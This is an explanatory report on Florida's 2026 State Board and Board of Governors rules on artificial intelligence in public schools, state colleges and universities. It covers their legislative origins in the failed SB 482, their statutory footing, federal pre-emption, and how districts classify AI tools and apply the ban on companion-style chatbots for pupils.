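# Florida's 2026 rules on artificial intelligence in public schools, colleges and universities

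## The three measures and the boards behind them

In 2026 Florida's education boards took up three measures on artificial intelligence (AI) in public education. The State Board of Education, which makes rules for public schools and state colleges, approved two of them on 16 September: an amendment to its internet safety rule for school districts and charter schools ("the school rule") and a new rule for the 28 state colleges ("the college rule"). The Board of Governors, which runs the 12 state universities, has been considering a third, which would put a statement about AI in every course syllabus ("the syllabus requirement"). Each measure requires a lower-level body, such as a county school board or a college's trustees, to adopt a policy, and specifies some of what that policy must contain. None of the three bans AI from teaching.

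Both approved rules define AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. Generative AI is the narrower group of systems that produce new text, images, audio or video by imitating the data they learned from. A chatbot that drafts an essay is generative AI, while a program that uses attendance and marks to predict which pupils will fail algebra is AI but not generative. The difference affects who has to do what, because most of the school rule concerns generative tools that pupils use, while the college rule's definition of a teaching tool is not limited to generative AI.

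### Who governs what

The Florida Constitution divides public education between two state boards. The governor appoints the seven members of the State Board of Education to staggered four-year terms, and the state Senate confirms them. The board appoints the Commissioner of Education, who heads the Department of Education, and the department drafts the board's rules. In June, according to WGCU's *New requirement given to Florida's schools* (2026), the department told districts to add AI to their internet safety policies and scheduled a workshop on the draft for 22 June. The department also proposed the college rule, as CBS News reported in *Florida moves to regulate AI in public colleges and K-12 schools*. The *State Board of Education Agenda* (2026) for the September meeting at Polk State College lists both texts as action items.

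The State Board oversees 67 school districts, one for each county, and each district's voters elect its school board. Charter schools are also public schools, but a non-profit governing board runs each one under a contract, usually with the district. The 28 state colleges, most of which began as community colleges, mainly award two-year degrees and job certificates, along with some bachelor's degrees. The governor appoints each college's board of trustees.

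The universities answer to the Board of Governors, which has 17 members. The governor appoints 14 of them to seven-year terms, again with Senate confirmation. The other three are a faculty representative, a student representative and the Commissioner of Education, who works for the State Board of Education and votes on the Board of Governors. Each university also has 13 trustees. The governor picks six, the Board of Governors picks five, and the heads of the faculty senate and the student body hold the last two seats. The Florida Board of Governors' *University Board of Trustees Powers and Duties* (2026), known as Regulation 1.001, gives the trustees their powers over how each campus is run. The syllabus requirement would be added to that regulation.

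This is the background to the phrase "DeSantis administration" in Waagmeester's (2026) Florida Phoenix article, *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD*, which describes the state bodies as acting together. Governor Ron DeSantis took office in January 2019. State Board terms last four years, so he has filled or renewed all seven seats, and he has also filled most of the Board of Governors. In March, WLRN (2026) reported his worry that students would leave their term papers to AI and stop thinking. In one documented case of the boards working together, the state's higher education governing bodies sent a joint reply on 18 August to a "Call to Action" on AI from the US Department of Education, according to The EDU Ledger's *Florida Moves to Enact AI Rules Across K-12 and Higher Education*.

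People DeSantis chose made these decisions, but that does not show that his office wrote them. Both boards have their own powers and can adopt rules without the governor's signature. The agenda papers list department and board staff as presenters and do not mention the governor's office, which did not answer the Florida Phoenix's request for comment. DeSantis's last term ends in January 2027, about six months before school districts must comply, and elected school boards, which he does not appoint, will do most of the work.

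### Statutes, rules and local policies

A duty can come from a statute, a State Board rule or a local policy. A statute is an act of the Legislature. A State Board rule has the force of law, but the board can make rules only within the powers a statute gives it, and anyone substantially affected by a rule can challenge it before a state administrative judge. A school board or board of trustees adopts a local policy at its own meeting, and the policy binds that institution's staff and students. Parents will mostly see the school rule as a local policy in their district's policy manual.

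If a rule is likely to cost more than $1 million over five years, Florida law requires the Legislature to ratify it before it takes effect. Waagmeester reported that the school rule was not expected to need ratification.

The school rule draws its authority from existing statutes on student records, internet safety policies and the protection of pupils' data online. No Florida statute deals specifically with AI teaching tools, because the 2026 bill that would have created one failed. The rule's cover sheet, the Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026), cites section 1002.33(3) as authority, which covers applications to open a charter school. The text of the rule cites section 1002.22(3), from the statute on student records, which fits the subject. The cover sheet's citation looks like a slip, though a district's lawyers would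 want to confirm this against the final version.

The Board of Governors calls its rules "regulations". Its authority to make them comes directly from Article IX, section 7 of the state constitution, so it does not need a statute on AI. The board has its own procedure for making regulations, and a Florida statute requires that procedure to include a way for affected people to challenge an unlawful regulation, with review in the appeal court for the district that contains either the board's headquarters or the university's main campus.

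### What each measure requires

The school rule amends Florida's existing rule on internet safety. The earlier version, in the Florida Administrative Code's *Internet Safety Policy*, required every district and charter board to adopt a policy by 1 September each year, covering school devices and any private device on a school network. The amendment, in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, adds fifteen numbered minimum requirements for "artificial intelligence instructional tools", meaning generative AI applications that a school makes available to pupils for educational purposes. Schools must tell parents when they approve such a tool, and a pupil may use it directly only if a parent opts in. Districts must give tools for the youngest pupils an additional review, publish a list of approved tools, and report the tools and their use to the department. A separate paragraph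 forbids policies that deploy AI designed to act as a pupil's friend or to meet social or emotional needs.

Under the consent provision in the September text, parents opt their children in. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida approves AI classroom rules requiring parental consent, new student safeguards* (2026), an account of the vote, also suggests an opt-in rule. Readers who followed the story over the summer may expect the reverse, since The EDU Ledger described a draft that let parents opt their children out.

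**The college rule.** The Florida Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions* lists six areas that each college's trustees must cover in one or more policies. They include compliance with privacy and copyright law, a list of approved tools, and a definition or framework for AI literacy. Students may not use AI on graded work unless the course instructor explicitly permits it. The policies must also address staff, administrators and guests.

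Both rules rely on FERPA, the federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974. It applies to schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education, and it gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records, ask for corrections and control most disclosures to outsiders. Those rights pass to the student at 18, or on entering college at any age. The school rule requires tools to keep records of pupils' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can inspect them. A 16-year-old taking a college course generally holds the FERPA rights over the college's records herself, so the college rule separately requires notice to the parents of enrolled minors when a course will have those students use an AI tool directly.

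**The syllabus requirement.** This is by far the shortest of the three measures. The Florida Board of Governors' *Proposed AI Transparency Language* (2026), an item for its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity, would require university trustees to establish policies making all course syllabi disclose how faculty use AI and how students may use it. It requires nothing more, and a professor could satisfy it with a sentence permitting all AI use or none. More may follow, since the board's *Minutes March 25 2026* (2026) report that the task force's chair said it aimed to publish a final report with recommendations for AI use across the university system.

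| Measure | Who must comply | Core duty | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School rule (Rule 6A-1.0957, amended) | School boards of the 67 districts; charter school governing boards | Add AI tools to the internet safety policy, with parental opt-in and a ban on companion features | 1 July 2027 | State Board approved it on 16 September 2026; effective date to be confirmed |
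| College rule (Rule 6A-14.0719, new) | Trustees of the 28 state colleges | Adopt AI policies in six areas | None stated | State Board approved it on 16 September 2026; effective date to be confirmed |
| Syllabus requirement (Regulation 1.001, proposed amendment) | Trustees of the 12 state universities | Require every syllabus to disclose faculty use and permitted student use of AI | None stated | Apparently still a proposal |

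Kissel (2026), in *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*, and Goñi-Lessan (2026), in *State board approves artificial intelligence guidelines for K-12 Schools, colleges*, both reported the September votes the next day. The effective dates are less certain. After a vote, the department files the rule with Florida's Department of State, and it normally takes effect 20 days later, so both rules are probably in force by now. But the texts that went to the board leave the date blank in their history lines, and a board can change wording at the meeting, so anyone drafting a policy should work from the final version in the Florida Administrative Code. The exact date hardly matters for districts, because their rule gives them until July 2027. The college rule has no such grace period, so colleges could have to comply as soon as it takes effect.

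The syllabus requirement has moved more slowly. It first appeared in June in the Florida Board of Governors' *Public Notice of Intent to Amend Board of Governors’ Regulation 1.001* (2026), which combined it with changes on what trustees may do after leaving office and on universities' neutrality in political disputes. The board then listed a notice with the same title for 3 September, without the provision on former trustees. Approving a notice only opens a 14-day public comment period, and the regulation changes when the board votes again at a later meeting. An earlier amendment to the same regulation, on H-1B work visas, followed this process. The Florida Board of Governors' *Agenda Item for Board Action 6* (2026) records approval of the notice on 29 January, then a review of comments, then a text ready for the final vote. No record of a final vote on the syllabus requirement had been found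 by early December. Because the requirement shares an amendment with the neutrality policy, a delay does not necessarily mean that anyone objects to the AI part.

### How far "from pre-K to Ph.D." is true

At the upper end, the phrase is accurate for courses, since "all course syllabi" would include those of doctoral seminars, but the requirement would not reach dissertations that have no syllabus, as is often the case. The phrase is accurate only for state institutions, because none of the three measures covers the University of Miami or Florida's other private universities.

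The school rule's stated purpose refers to AI in "Florida public schools". It defines an "institution" by reference to subsections (2), (4) and (5) of section 1000.04, Florida Statutes, which lists the parts of the public education system. Subsection (2) covers public K-12 education, which includes charter schools, university-run laboratory schools, and the career centres and adult classes that districts run. An adult learning welding at a district technical college therefore comes under the school rule, not the college rule. Subsections (4) and (5) cover the Florida School for the Deaf and the Blind and the Florida Virtual School, which teaches online. The definition leaves out subsection (1), which covers early learning.

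Yet the same rule requires extra review of tools for "Voluntary Prekindergarten through grade 5". Voluntary Prekindergarten (VPK) is the state's free programme for four-year-olds, and most of the children in it attend private centres. The two provisions are consistent if the review applies to the VPK classes that districts and charter schools run. A private provider has no duty under the rule, even though the state pays for its VPK places.

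The rule also leaves a gap among public schools. Its operative sentence places the duty to adopt a policy on "each district school board and charter school governing board". The School for the Deaf and the Blind and the Florida Virtual School have their own trustees, who are neither. Read literally, the rule counts both schools as institutions but doesn't require their trustees to adopt a policy. The department may expect them to follow it anyway, and an exemption for an online school would be odd.

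The internet safety rule has covered charter school governing boards since 2023, and the amendment names them again. The rule applies even though section 1002.33, which makes charter schools public schools, exempts them from much of the state's education code.

The rule does not cover private schools or the pupils who attend them on state scholarships, commonly called vouchers. Every school-age child in Florida has been eligible for a voucher since 2023. The duty falls on the body that runs the school, so public funding for a pupil does not bring a private school under the rule. Home education is excluded for the same reason. A home-educated or voucher-funded child who takes a single class at a district school would come under that district's policy for the class, because the rule defines a student as anyone who attends the school and on whom it keeps education records. A home-educated teenager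 taking a state college course would come under the college's policy.

The failed bill would also have applied to private schools that gave students access to an AI teaching tool, according to a Florida Senate staff analysis. It would have affected private VPK providers too, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra.

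## From a failed bill to board rules

The failed bill dealt mostly with consumers and technology companies, and its school provisions were added late. In December 2025 DeSantis proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" for Florida, and Tom Leek, a Republican senator from Ormond Beach, sponsored it as Senate Bill 482 (SB 482). The bill would have required companies to tell people when they were talking to a machine, given parents control over their children's conversations with chatbots, and barred public bodies from buying AI from firms tied to China, Russia and five other countries.

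Senators added the school provisions at the bill's last committee stop, according to the Miami Herald's *DeSantis' push for 'AI Bill of Rights' reaches Florida's K-12 schools*. Few districts then had much AI policy of their own. A University of Florida analysis cited by the Herald found that fewer than a quarter of districts mentioned AI in their student codes of conduct, and those that did mostly addressed cheating. Leek told the committee that AI companies specialising in education had advised on the bill's definitions. The school rule now contains one of those definitions almost unchanged.

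### SB 482 in the Senate and the House

Senator Erin Grall, a Republican from Vero Beach, wanted tighter limits. She told the committee she was astonished that any state-funded programme would let AI interact with the youngest children. Her floor amendment of 25 February (Florida Senate, *Senate Amendment*, 2026) would have barred schools from using AI instructional tools with pupils, or giving pupils access to them, before grade 6, when children are about 11. From grade 6, pupils would have needed a parent to opt them in.

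Leek replaced her text with his own, the Florida Senate's *Senate Substitute for Amendment (562678)* (2026). It kept the ban on AI use before grade 6, with exceptions for use that school staff directed and supervised, translation and similar support for pupils learning English, and support for pupils with a documented disability. Parents could opt their children out instead of having to opt them in. The exception for supervised use removed most of the ban's effect, since a teacher directs and supervises nearly everything that happens in a primary classroom. The ban would mainly have stopped young children from using the tools by themselves, for instance for homework.

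Under both texts, a school had to notify parents before giving a student a login. The notice had to name the tool, explain its purpose and describe how students would use it. If a parent refused, a public school had to offer a comparable activity without penalty. Vendors had to let parents see the account, either through a read-only login or by answering a written request within 30 days.

The Senate adopted Leek's substitute on 4 March 2026 and passed the bill the same day by 35 votes to 2. The bill reached the House on 5 March, eight days before the session was due to end, but did not pass there. The House's own version, HB 1395, had already stalled. *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a March note from the law firm Rumberger Kirk, cites a News Service of Florida report that the House had assigned HB 1395 to four committees, historically a sign that the leadership is reluctant.

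House Speaker Daniel Perez had explained his objection to reporters, saying that AI "should be dealt with by the federal government" and doubting the state's ability to regulate technology of any kind. Leek's answer, as the Miami Herald reported it, was "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you." Perez does not seem to have said anything against parental notice or opt-outs in schools. This matters for the later school rule, because its opponents could point to the bill's failure as evidence of what the Legislature wanted.

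Supporters tried again in a special session in April with SB 2-D, from Senator Jason Brodeur. It repeated the AI Bill of Rights with much the same school provisions, including the grade 6 line, the opt-out and the coverage of private schools, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) of 24 April. That bill did not become law either. The Senate's amendments show that the failed measure did address AI in schools, although WGCU reported in June that it had not.

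### What the school rule took from the bill

In June, within weeks of the special session, the department began work on the school rule. It almost certainly worked from the bill, because the two texts share so much wording. Both define an AI instructional tool as software "made available to a student by an educational entity for educational purposes" and give the same examples, from tutoring to feedback. The bill defined "educational entity", but the Florida Department of Education's *6A-1.0957 Internet Safety Policy* defines "institution" instead, so the phrase looks like a leftover. The department did narrow the definition of an AI instructional tool to generative AI.

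| Subject | Grall's amendment | SB 482 as the Senate passed it | School rule, September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grade 6 | No use or access | No access, with exceptions for supervised use, English learners and disability | Access allowed after an additional review |
| Parent's choice | Opt-in | Opt-out | Opt-in |
| If the parent refuses | Comparable activity, without penalty | Comparable activity, without penalty | A non-AI tool of comparable quality and access |
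| Parent's view of the child's use | Read-only login, or information within 30 days of a request | Same | Tool must keep records of interactions for at least 30 days |
| Companion features | Outside the definition of an instructional tool | Same | Districts may not adopt policies that deploy them |
| Private schools | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The rule therefore has looser age restrictions than the Senate's bill and stricter consent requirements. A seven-year-old could use an approved tool unsupervised at home if the tool had passed the additional review and a parent had opted in. The department went back to Grall's position on consent, which the Senate had replaced.

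The 30-day periods in the bill and the rule are different. The bill gave vendors 30 days to answer a parent and expressly did not require anyone to create or keep a transcript. The rule requires at least 30 days of records. This is a new burden on vendors, and some products may need changes to comply.

The rule includes none of the bill's consumer provisions. The bill's ban on vendors tied to certain foreign governments has only a weak counterpart in the rule, an instruction to "prioritize" vendors that store and process student data in the United States. Districts are still restricted, however, because a 2023 law already bars state and local bodies from contracts that would give vendors with those foreign ties access to people's identifying information, according to the Senate's analysis of SB 2-D.

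### How the rule was made

State Board rules go through the procedure in chapter 120 of the Florida Statutes, the state's Administrative Procedure Act. (The Board of Governors uses a separate procedure for the universities.)

1. The agency publishes a notice of rule development in the Florida Administrative Register, the state's official journal of agency notices. It must hold a workshop if someone asks for one in writing, unless the agency head explains why a workshop is unnecessary. A notice in the Florida Administrative Register for another State Board rule shows the usual form, with an online workshop and a web page for comments. For the school rule, the department scheduled workshops for 22 June and 5 August.
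2. The agency publishes the proposed rule, with its full text and the statutes behind it, at least 28 days before it acts. For a vote on 16 September, that meant by 19 August. Anyone then has 21 days to send information about costs or suggest a cheaper alternative.
3. The agency considers what the rule will cost. The statute encourages a written estimate for any rule, as the Florida Public Service Commission (2026) noted in a rulemaking of its own, and requires one above certain thresholds.
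4. Staff of the Joint Administrative Procedures Committee, a committee of the Legislature, check whether the statutes support the rule. The committee can object but cannot veto.
5. The board holds a hearing and votes. These can happen at the same meeting. For another rule on the September agenda, the Florida Administrative Register gave the board meeting itself as the hearing.
6. The department files the approved text with the Department of State, and the 20-day wait for it to take effect begins.

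In late July, The Capitolist's *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools* (2026) described a draft that let parents cap the time a child spent on AI tools. The September text dropped that option. When FOX 13, a Tampa television station, asked five school districts about the draft shortly before the August workshop, Hillsborough and Pasco said they were waiting for the department. Manatee said it could update its existing AI policy, and Sarasota planned to track permissions in the student information system it already used for other parental consents. Polk declined to comment.

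At the September meeting, Commissioner Henry Mack told the board that AI was already in classrooms. He said the rules were "about keeping Florida in front rather than reacting", according to Vero Patriot's *Board of Education Reviews New Rules Regulating AI in Classrooms* (2026). The board then approved the school rule, Kissel reported.

The draft before the August workshop gave districts until 1 January 2027 to adopt a policy, according to FOX 13's *Florida Department of Education to hold online workshop on AI classroom guidelines*. By 28 August, when Waagmeester wrote about the proposal, the deadline was 1 July 2027. The board's papers contain no explanation for the change, but the later date has practical advantages. A January deadline would have left each school board about 15 weeks after the vote to draft a policy, hold a hearing and adopt it. It would also have introduced the opt-in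 halfway through a school year, when pupils were already using some of the tools. The July date falls in the summer break and on the first day of the districts' financial year.

The department had dealt with a short deadline before. The board adopted the original internet safety rule on 19 July 2023, it took effect on 22 August, and the first policies were due on 1 September. *New State Board of Education Rule* (Burns, 2023), a memo from the chancellor of public schools to superintendents, set out the new requirements on the day the policies were due.

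The department's expectation that the school rule would not need ratification by the Legislature is open to question. Costs to local government bodies count towards the $1 million threshold, which is equivalent to only about $3,000 per district per year across 67 districts over five years, before counting charter schools. The rule requires training for teachers and administrators, records of consent, a public list of tools and reports on how often pupils use them. Districts might cover much of this with existing training days and software, which is perhaps how the department reached its view. The notice of the proposed rule must state whether the agency expects ratification to be necessary and what information it relied on, so a district's lawyers can check. If the rule did need ratification, approval would depend partly on the House, which declined to pass SB 482.

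### Whether the statutes support the school rule

Florida's test for agency rules is strict. Under sections 120.52(8) and 120.536(1), an agency needs both a grant of power to make rules and a specific law for the rule to carry out. A rule is not valid merely because it is sensible or reasonably related to a statute's purpose. In *Southwest Florida Water Management District v. Save the Manatee Club* (2000), a state appeal court asked whether the statute authorised the rule at all, and rejected arguments about whether the authority was detailed enough.

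The school rule cites these provisions:

- Section 1001.02(1) and (2)(n) gives the State Board a general power to make rules within its statutory authority. It cannot support an AI mandate without a more specific law beside it.
- Section 1003.02(1)(g) requires district school boards to have an internet safety policy. The policy must limit pupils to age-appropriate material, protect them in electronic communications and keep them off applications that do not protect their personal information.
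- Section 1002.22 covers parents' and pupils' rights over education records.
- Section 1006.1494, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, restricts what operators of school websites and apps may do with pupils' data, including selling it or using it to build profiles.

The last two are new. The Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of New Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2023) cited only the general power and the internet safety provision. The longer list suggests the department saw that internet safety alone would not cover everything in the amendment.

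The case for much of the rule is good. The Legislature has already required internet safety policies, and an AI tutor that runs in a browser is an online service like any other. The vetting of online services, parents' access to records and the bans on selling pupils' data have a fairly direct basis in the statutes cited. So does the extra review for young children, since the internet safety provision is partly about age-appropriate material. The companion ban is harder to justify from those statutes, though the department could argue that it protects pupils in electronic communications.

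Other requirements are not obviously about internet safety, education records or data protection. Districts must make sure that tools are "viewpoint neutral", review whether they improve results, deal with plagiarism, train staff and report how long pupils spend on each tool. A tool that runs entirely on a school laptop, with no internet connection, would meet the rule's definition but fall outside the internet safety provision. Charter schools raise a separate problem, because section 1003.02 sets out the duties of district school boards and the rule's text cites no charter school statute.

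Opponents could add that the Legislature considered direct mandates, including SB 482, and did not pass them. A closer example is SB 1194, by Senator Shevrin Jones, a Democrat. *An act relating to artificial intelligence in education* (Jones, 2026) would have required the State Board to adopt statewide AI standards and policies, and the department to train teachers and check districts' compliance. The bill died in committee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 1194* (2026) page. They could argue that the bill would have been unnecessary if the board already had this power.

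This argument is weaker than it looks. Bills fail for many reasons, and courts are wary of reading much into a failure. The Senate passed SB 482 almost unanimously, and the objection that stopped it in the House was about states regulating technology. Legislators also often propose requiring an agency to do things it could already choose to do. SB 482 would also have done things no State Board rule could do under existing law, such as regulating private schools' AI tools. The better argument against the rule is that no specific statute authorizes some of its requirements.

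The requirements on data, records and age-appropriateness would probably survive a challenge, but those on viewpoint neutrality, effectiveness and usage reports are more vulnerable. The department may be able to fix some of the gaps. The rule refers to section 1006.28, on objections to school materials, and section 1000.05, on discrimination, but its authority line lists neither. The department could add them if they give it the power it needs. An administrative judge can strike down part of a rule and leave the rest, so a successful challenge would not necessarily free districts from the whole policy.

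The college rule has a stronger legal basis. The Florida Department of Education cites section 1001.02(6), which requires the State Board to set minimum standards for state colleges that will ensure the quality of education. The rule's stated purpose is worded much the same way, and a policy on AI in graded work falls well within that purpose.

No challenge to either rule had been reported by early December, but administrative cases seldom make the news before a decision. The docket of the state's Division of Administrative Hearings is a more reliable check. Someone who challenges a proposed rule must meet short deadlines, including one of ten days after the final hearing, and the agency then has to show that the rule is valid. Once a rule is in force, an affected person can challenge it at any time but has to prove that it is invalid. A school board, a parent or a vendor whose product the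 rule excludes could plausibly claim to be affected. The Florida Education Association, the state's main teachers' union, seems less likely to sue over the idea of regulation, because its president, Andrew Spar, told Waagmeester that there must be rules to protect children. He also wanted no extra work for educators without extra support.

### The federal dispute

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a single national framework for AI with minimal burdens. It set up a group in the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws and required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. The order's main targets are state laws that burden innovation, regulate commerce between states or force AI models to alter truthful outputs. Perez's view that AI was a federal matter was close to the president's, and DeSantis opposed both men.

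DeSantis replied that an executive order cannot pre-empt state law and that states may set stricter protections, according to Rumberger Kirk. He was right about the order, because pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The administration can sue a state, but it needs grounds in the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and no general pre-emption statute appears to have passed since.

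Even if one did, it would probably not reach the school rule. The order calls for a legislative proposal that exempts state laws on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and the school rule concerns both. For constitutional reasons, courts also won't read a federal statute as coming between a state and its local governments unless Congress has said so very clearly. On that basis, the US Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) that a federal telecommunications law did not stop Missouri from barring its own cities from offering phone service. Florida's school districts are local governments in this sense, and the rule governs which products they may give to pupils.

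SB 482 would have been easier to challenge than the school rule because its consumer provisions applied directly to chatbot companies, many of them in other states. The rule affects companies only if they want a school's business. Rumberger Kirk thought the order would have little effect on the bill's school provisions but saw some risk where a state requires AI developers to disclose information, which can raise First Amendment free speech questions. The school rule does require vendors seeking approval to disclose their tools' known instructional limitations, but a vendor that objects can decline to sell to schools, which makes a First Amendment claim harder to win.

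Federal money is a more realistic source of pressure. The order tells agencies to consider whether they can attach conditions to discretionary grants for states with AI laws the administration dislikes. Some broadband funding is already at risk, though a rule about classroom software seems an unlikely reason to withhold it.

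## Deciding which school AI tools are covered and which are forbidden

Nearly all of the school rule's fifteen requirements apply only to an "artificial intelligence instructional tool", so a district must decide which of its software meets that definition before it can notify parents or publish a list. The ban on companion features is a separate provision that can also apply to products outside the definition.

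### What counts as an AI instructional tool

A product falls under the definition in the Florida Department of Education's September text only if it meets four conditions.

1. Does it use generative AI? A chatbot does. A maths program that picks the next question from a bank that people wrote does not.
2. Does the school make it available to pupils? Buying licences or setting up accounts clearly counts. A teacher who tells a class to use a free chatbot for homework has probably made it available too, even if the district paid nothing. A pupil who finds the same chatbot at home did not get it from the school.
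3. Is it for an educational purpose? The rule's examples are instruction, tutoring, practice, feedback and assignments that a teacher sets. A chatbot on a school website that answers questions about bus times falls outside. A careers-advice bot is harder to place, though "educational purposes" is probably wide enough to include it.
4. Does it interact with pupils? A lesson planner that only teachers open does not, even if every worksheet it writes ends up on a pupil's desk.

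The interaction test comes from an exclusion at the end of the definition. The exclusion also removes systems whose purpose is "analyzing, classifying, predicting, detecting, or optimizing decision making based on existing data". The two parts are joined by "or", so either is enough to exclude a system. An early-warning system that predicts which pupils will miss school is excluded on both grounds. A reading program that listens to a child and flags the words she stumbled over interacts with her, but it is still excluded because it detects errors and generates nothing.

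A vendor could argue that the exclusion covers every chatbot, because language models literally work by predicting the next word from patterns in existing data. That reading would leave almost nothing in the definition, and an administrative judge would be unlikely to accept it. Someone could also argue that the rule reaches all machine learning, because the definition refers to "generative artificial intelligence, including machine learning". But machine learning is the wider category (any software that learns patterns from data), so it makes no sense as an example of generative AI. The phrase is left over from SB 482, where it followed the words "artificial intelligence", and the exclusion points strongly against this broader reading.

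Products that combine covered and excluded features will cause more trouble in practice. For example, an essay-marking program may classify a pupil's errors, which is excluded, and also write her advice, which falls within the definition. The rule doesn't settle whether a district should judge the whole product or each feature. The safer course is to treat the product as an AI instructional tool if any feature that pupils can reach generates content, or to switch that feature off. Vendors also add generative assistants to existing software through routine updates, so a product can come within the definition midway through the year without any decision by the school.

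### What changed between July and September

The department's July draft still used SB 482's definition of an AI instructional tool, which covered any kind of AI but excluded software with companion features. Software did not qualify if it was designed, marketed or configured to meet a pupil's social needs, simulate friendship, or use human-like features to keep the pupil interacting.

A homework tutor had to satisfy every requirement. Oddly, the definition of an AI instructional tool neither covered nor forbade a chatbot sold as a friend for lonely ten-year-olds, so the duties on notice, parental choice and records did not apply to it.

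This structure made sense in the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482 First Engrossed*, which had separate consumer rules for companion chatbots. A child would have needed a parent's consent to hold an account, the parent could have read the conversations and limited the child's time on the chatbot, and the platform would have had to remind the child at least once an hour that the chatbot was not human. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot excluded AI instructional tools, so each product belonged in one category or the other. The department copied the bill's school provisions but had no power to adopt its consumer rules.

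It may have intended a ban all along. Rumberger Kirk read the bill's definition as keeping companion products out of the classroom, and The Capitolist similarly described the July draft as a promise that approved tools would not simulate friendship. But a definition only determines which products the duties apply to, so a vendor's lawyer could have argued that a companion product was exempt.

The September text removes that argument. It narrows the definition to generative AI, so adaptive practice programs no longer fall under the notice and consent system, and it moves the companion features into a separate prohibition, paragraph (3)(f). School boards and charter boards "may not adopt policies that deploy any form of artificial intelligence" with those features. "Any form" is broader than generative AI, and the ban applies whether or not a tool has an educational purpose. A wellbeing app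 that only selects prewritten messages could therefore violate it. Waagmeester listed the new prohibitions on 28 August, so the department made the change within about a month of the July draft. The college rule kept the older structure.

The new wording still leaves a gap because it restricts only the policies a board may adopt. If a board's policy never mentions companions, the board has not adopted a policy that deploys them, and a teacher who brings a companion app into class on her own initiative arguably breaks no rule. A district can close this gap by writing the prohibition into its own policy as a rule for staff.

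### The three prohibitions

Each prohibition applies to AI that is "designed, marketed, or configured" to do the forbidden thing, and any one of the three is enough. Design covers the features the maker builds into a product. Marketing covers how the maker advertises it, so a product advertised as a friend for children is forbidden even if the school edition doesn't act like one. Configuration covers the settings a district or teacher chooses. A general chatbot that was acceptable when delivered breaks the ban once a teacher instructs it to act as each pupil's best friend.

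How pupils behave with a tool doesn't affect whether it counts as a companion product. A fractions tutor, for example, doesn't become one because a lonely boy starts confiding in it. SB 482 was stricter, since its definition of a companion chatbot depended partly on what a system was "capable of" doing. A district that sees pupils confiding in a tutor may still want to act, but paragraph (3)(f) doesn't require it to.

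**Social or emotional needs.** The bill referred only to social needs. The September text adds emotional needs and "Social Emotional Learning" (SEL), the teaching of skills such as managing feelings and getting on with others. SEL was already contentious in Florida, where the department rejected some maths textbooks in 2022 partly because they included it.

The rule defines none of these terms. SB 482 tied "social needs" to three behaviours: remembering earlier sessions to personalise and prolong the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a continuing personal dialogue. An AI tutor that remembers a pupil's trouble with decimals draws on earlier sessions but doesn't ask how she is feeling. The bill never became law, so it can only serve as a guide.

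The reference to social and emotional learning (SEL) is likely to cause the most disputes. Florida requires schools to teach older pupils resilience and other life skills, and an AI tool for those lessons would be hard to tell apart from one for SEL. Software that lets an autistic pupil rehearse conversations also looks forbidden, since paragraph (3)(f) has no exception for disability. Federal disability law might still require a district to provide such software if a pupil's individual education plan calls for it, and federal law would then prevail.

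The prohibition on simulated friendship is the easiest to apply to products such as Replika, whose main attraction is companionship. How it applies to role-play is less clear. A chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln imitates a person but doesn't simulate friendship. A Spanish practice bot that plays a classmate planning a trip to the cinema does simulate friendship with a student if the rule is read literally. The department can hardly have had that exercise in mind, but the wording contains no exception for it. Having the bot play a shopkeeper instead avoids the problem.

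**Human-like design.** Relationship-building or human-like features break the ban only if their purpose is to encourage a pupil to continue interacting, so a name, a voice or a cartoon face is not enough by itself. That purpose is hard to judge because every tutoring company wants pupils to keep practising.

An AI tutor may have an encouraging persona, and *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared two ways for a chatbot to be encouraging. In the study, 284 children aged 11 to 15, each paired with a parent, were shown two short conversations about a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot told her that it cared, was proud of her and would always be there. In the "transparent" version, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings and described what students generally experience. The children more often preferred the relational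 chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and felt closer to it (3.62 against 2.83). On average, those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety.

This suggests a workable line for tutors between encouraging the work and using a pretended relationship to bring the pupil back. The ban almost certainly allows "You fixed the sign error, now try the next one" and almost certainly forbids "I missed you yesterday." A "Coach Maya" who is always proud of the pupil falls between the two, and whether she is allowed depends on why the company created the character. A district will seldom see the design documents, so the company's sales claims about engagement and time spent may be the best evidence it can get.

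Children may find a chatbot less helpful without the warmth. Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful to the children, but the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 for the relational style and 3.88 for the transparent one, a wider gap than for trust. The children only read the conversations and never chatted with either version. The nearest evidence on longer exposure comes from adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a research review, describes a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which people who used a more relational AI became more attached to it and came to see it as a companion. The review also reports that many teenagers can know a chatbot is not a person and still feel that it is someone. If so, a notice that "Coach Maya is a computer program" would do little to change how pupils respond to her.

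### The evidence on minors and companion chatbots

Paragraph (3)(f) forbids counselling chatbots under any interpretation, because their whole function is to meet emotional needs. The ban applies even if a psychologist wrote the responses or a school counsellor reads the transcripts. The case for such a wide ban rests on some alarming incidents and research that is still limited.

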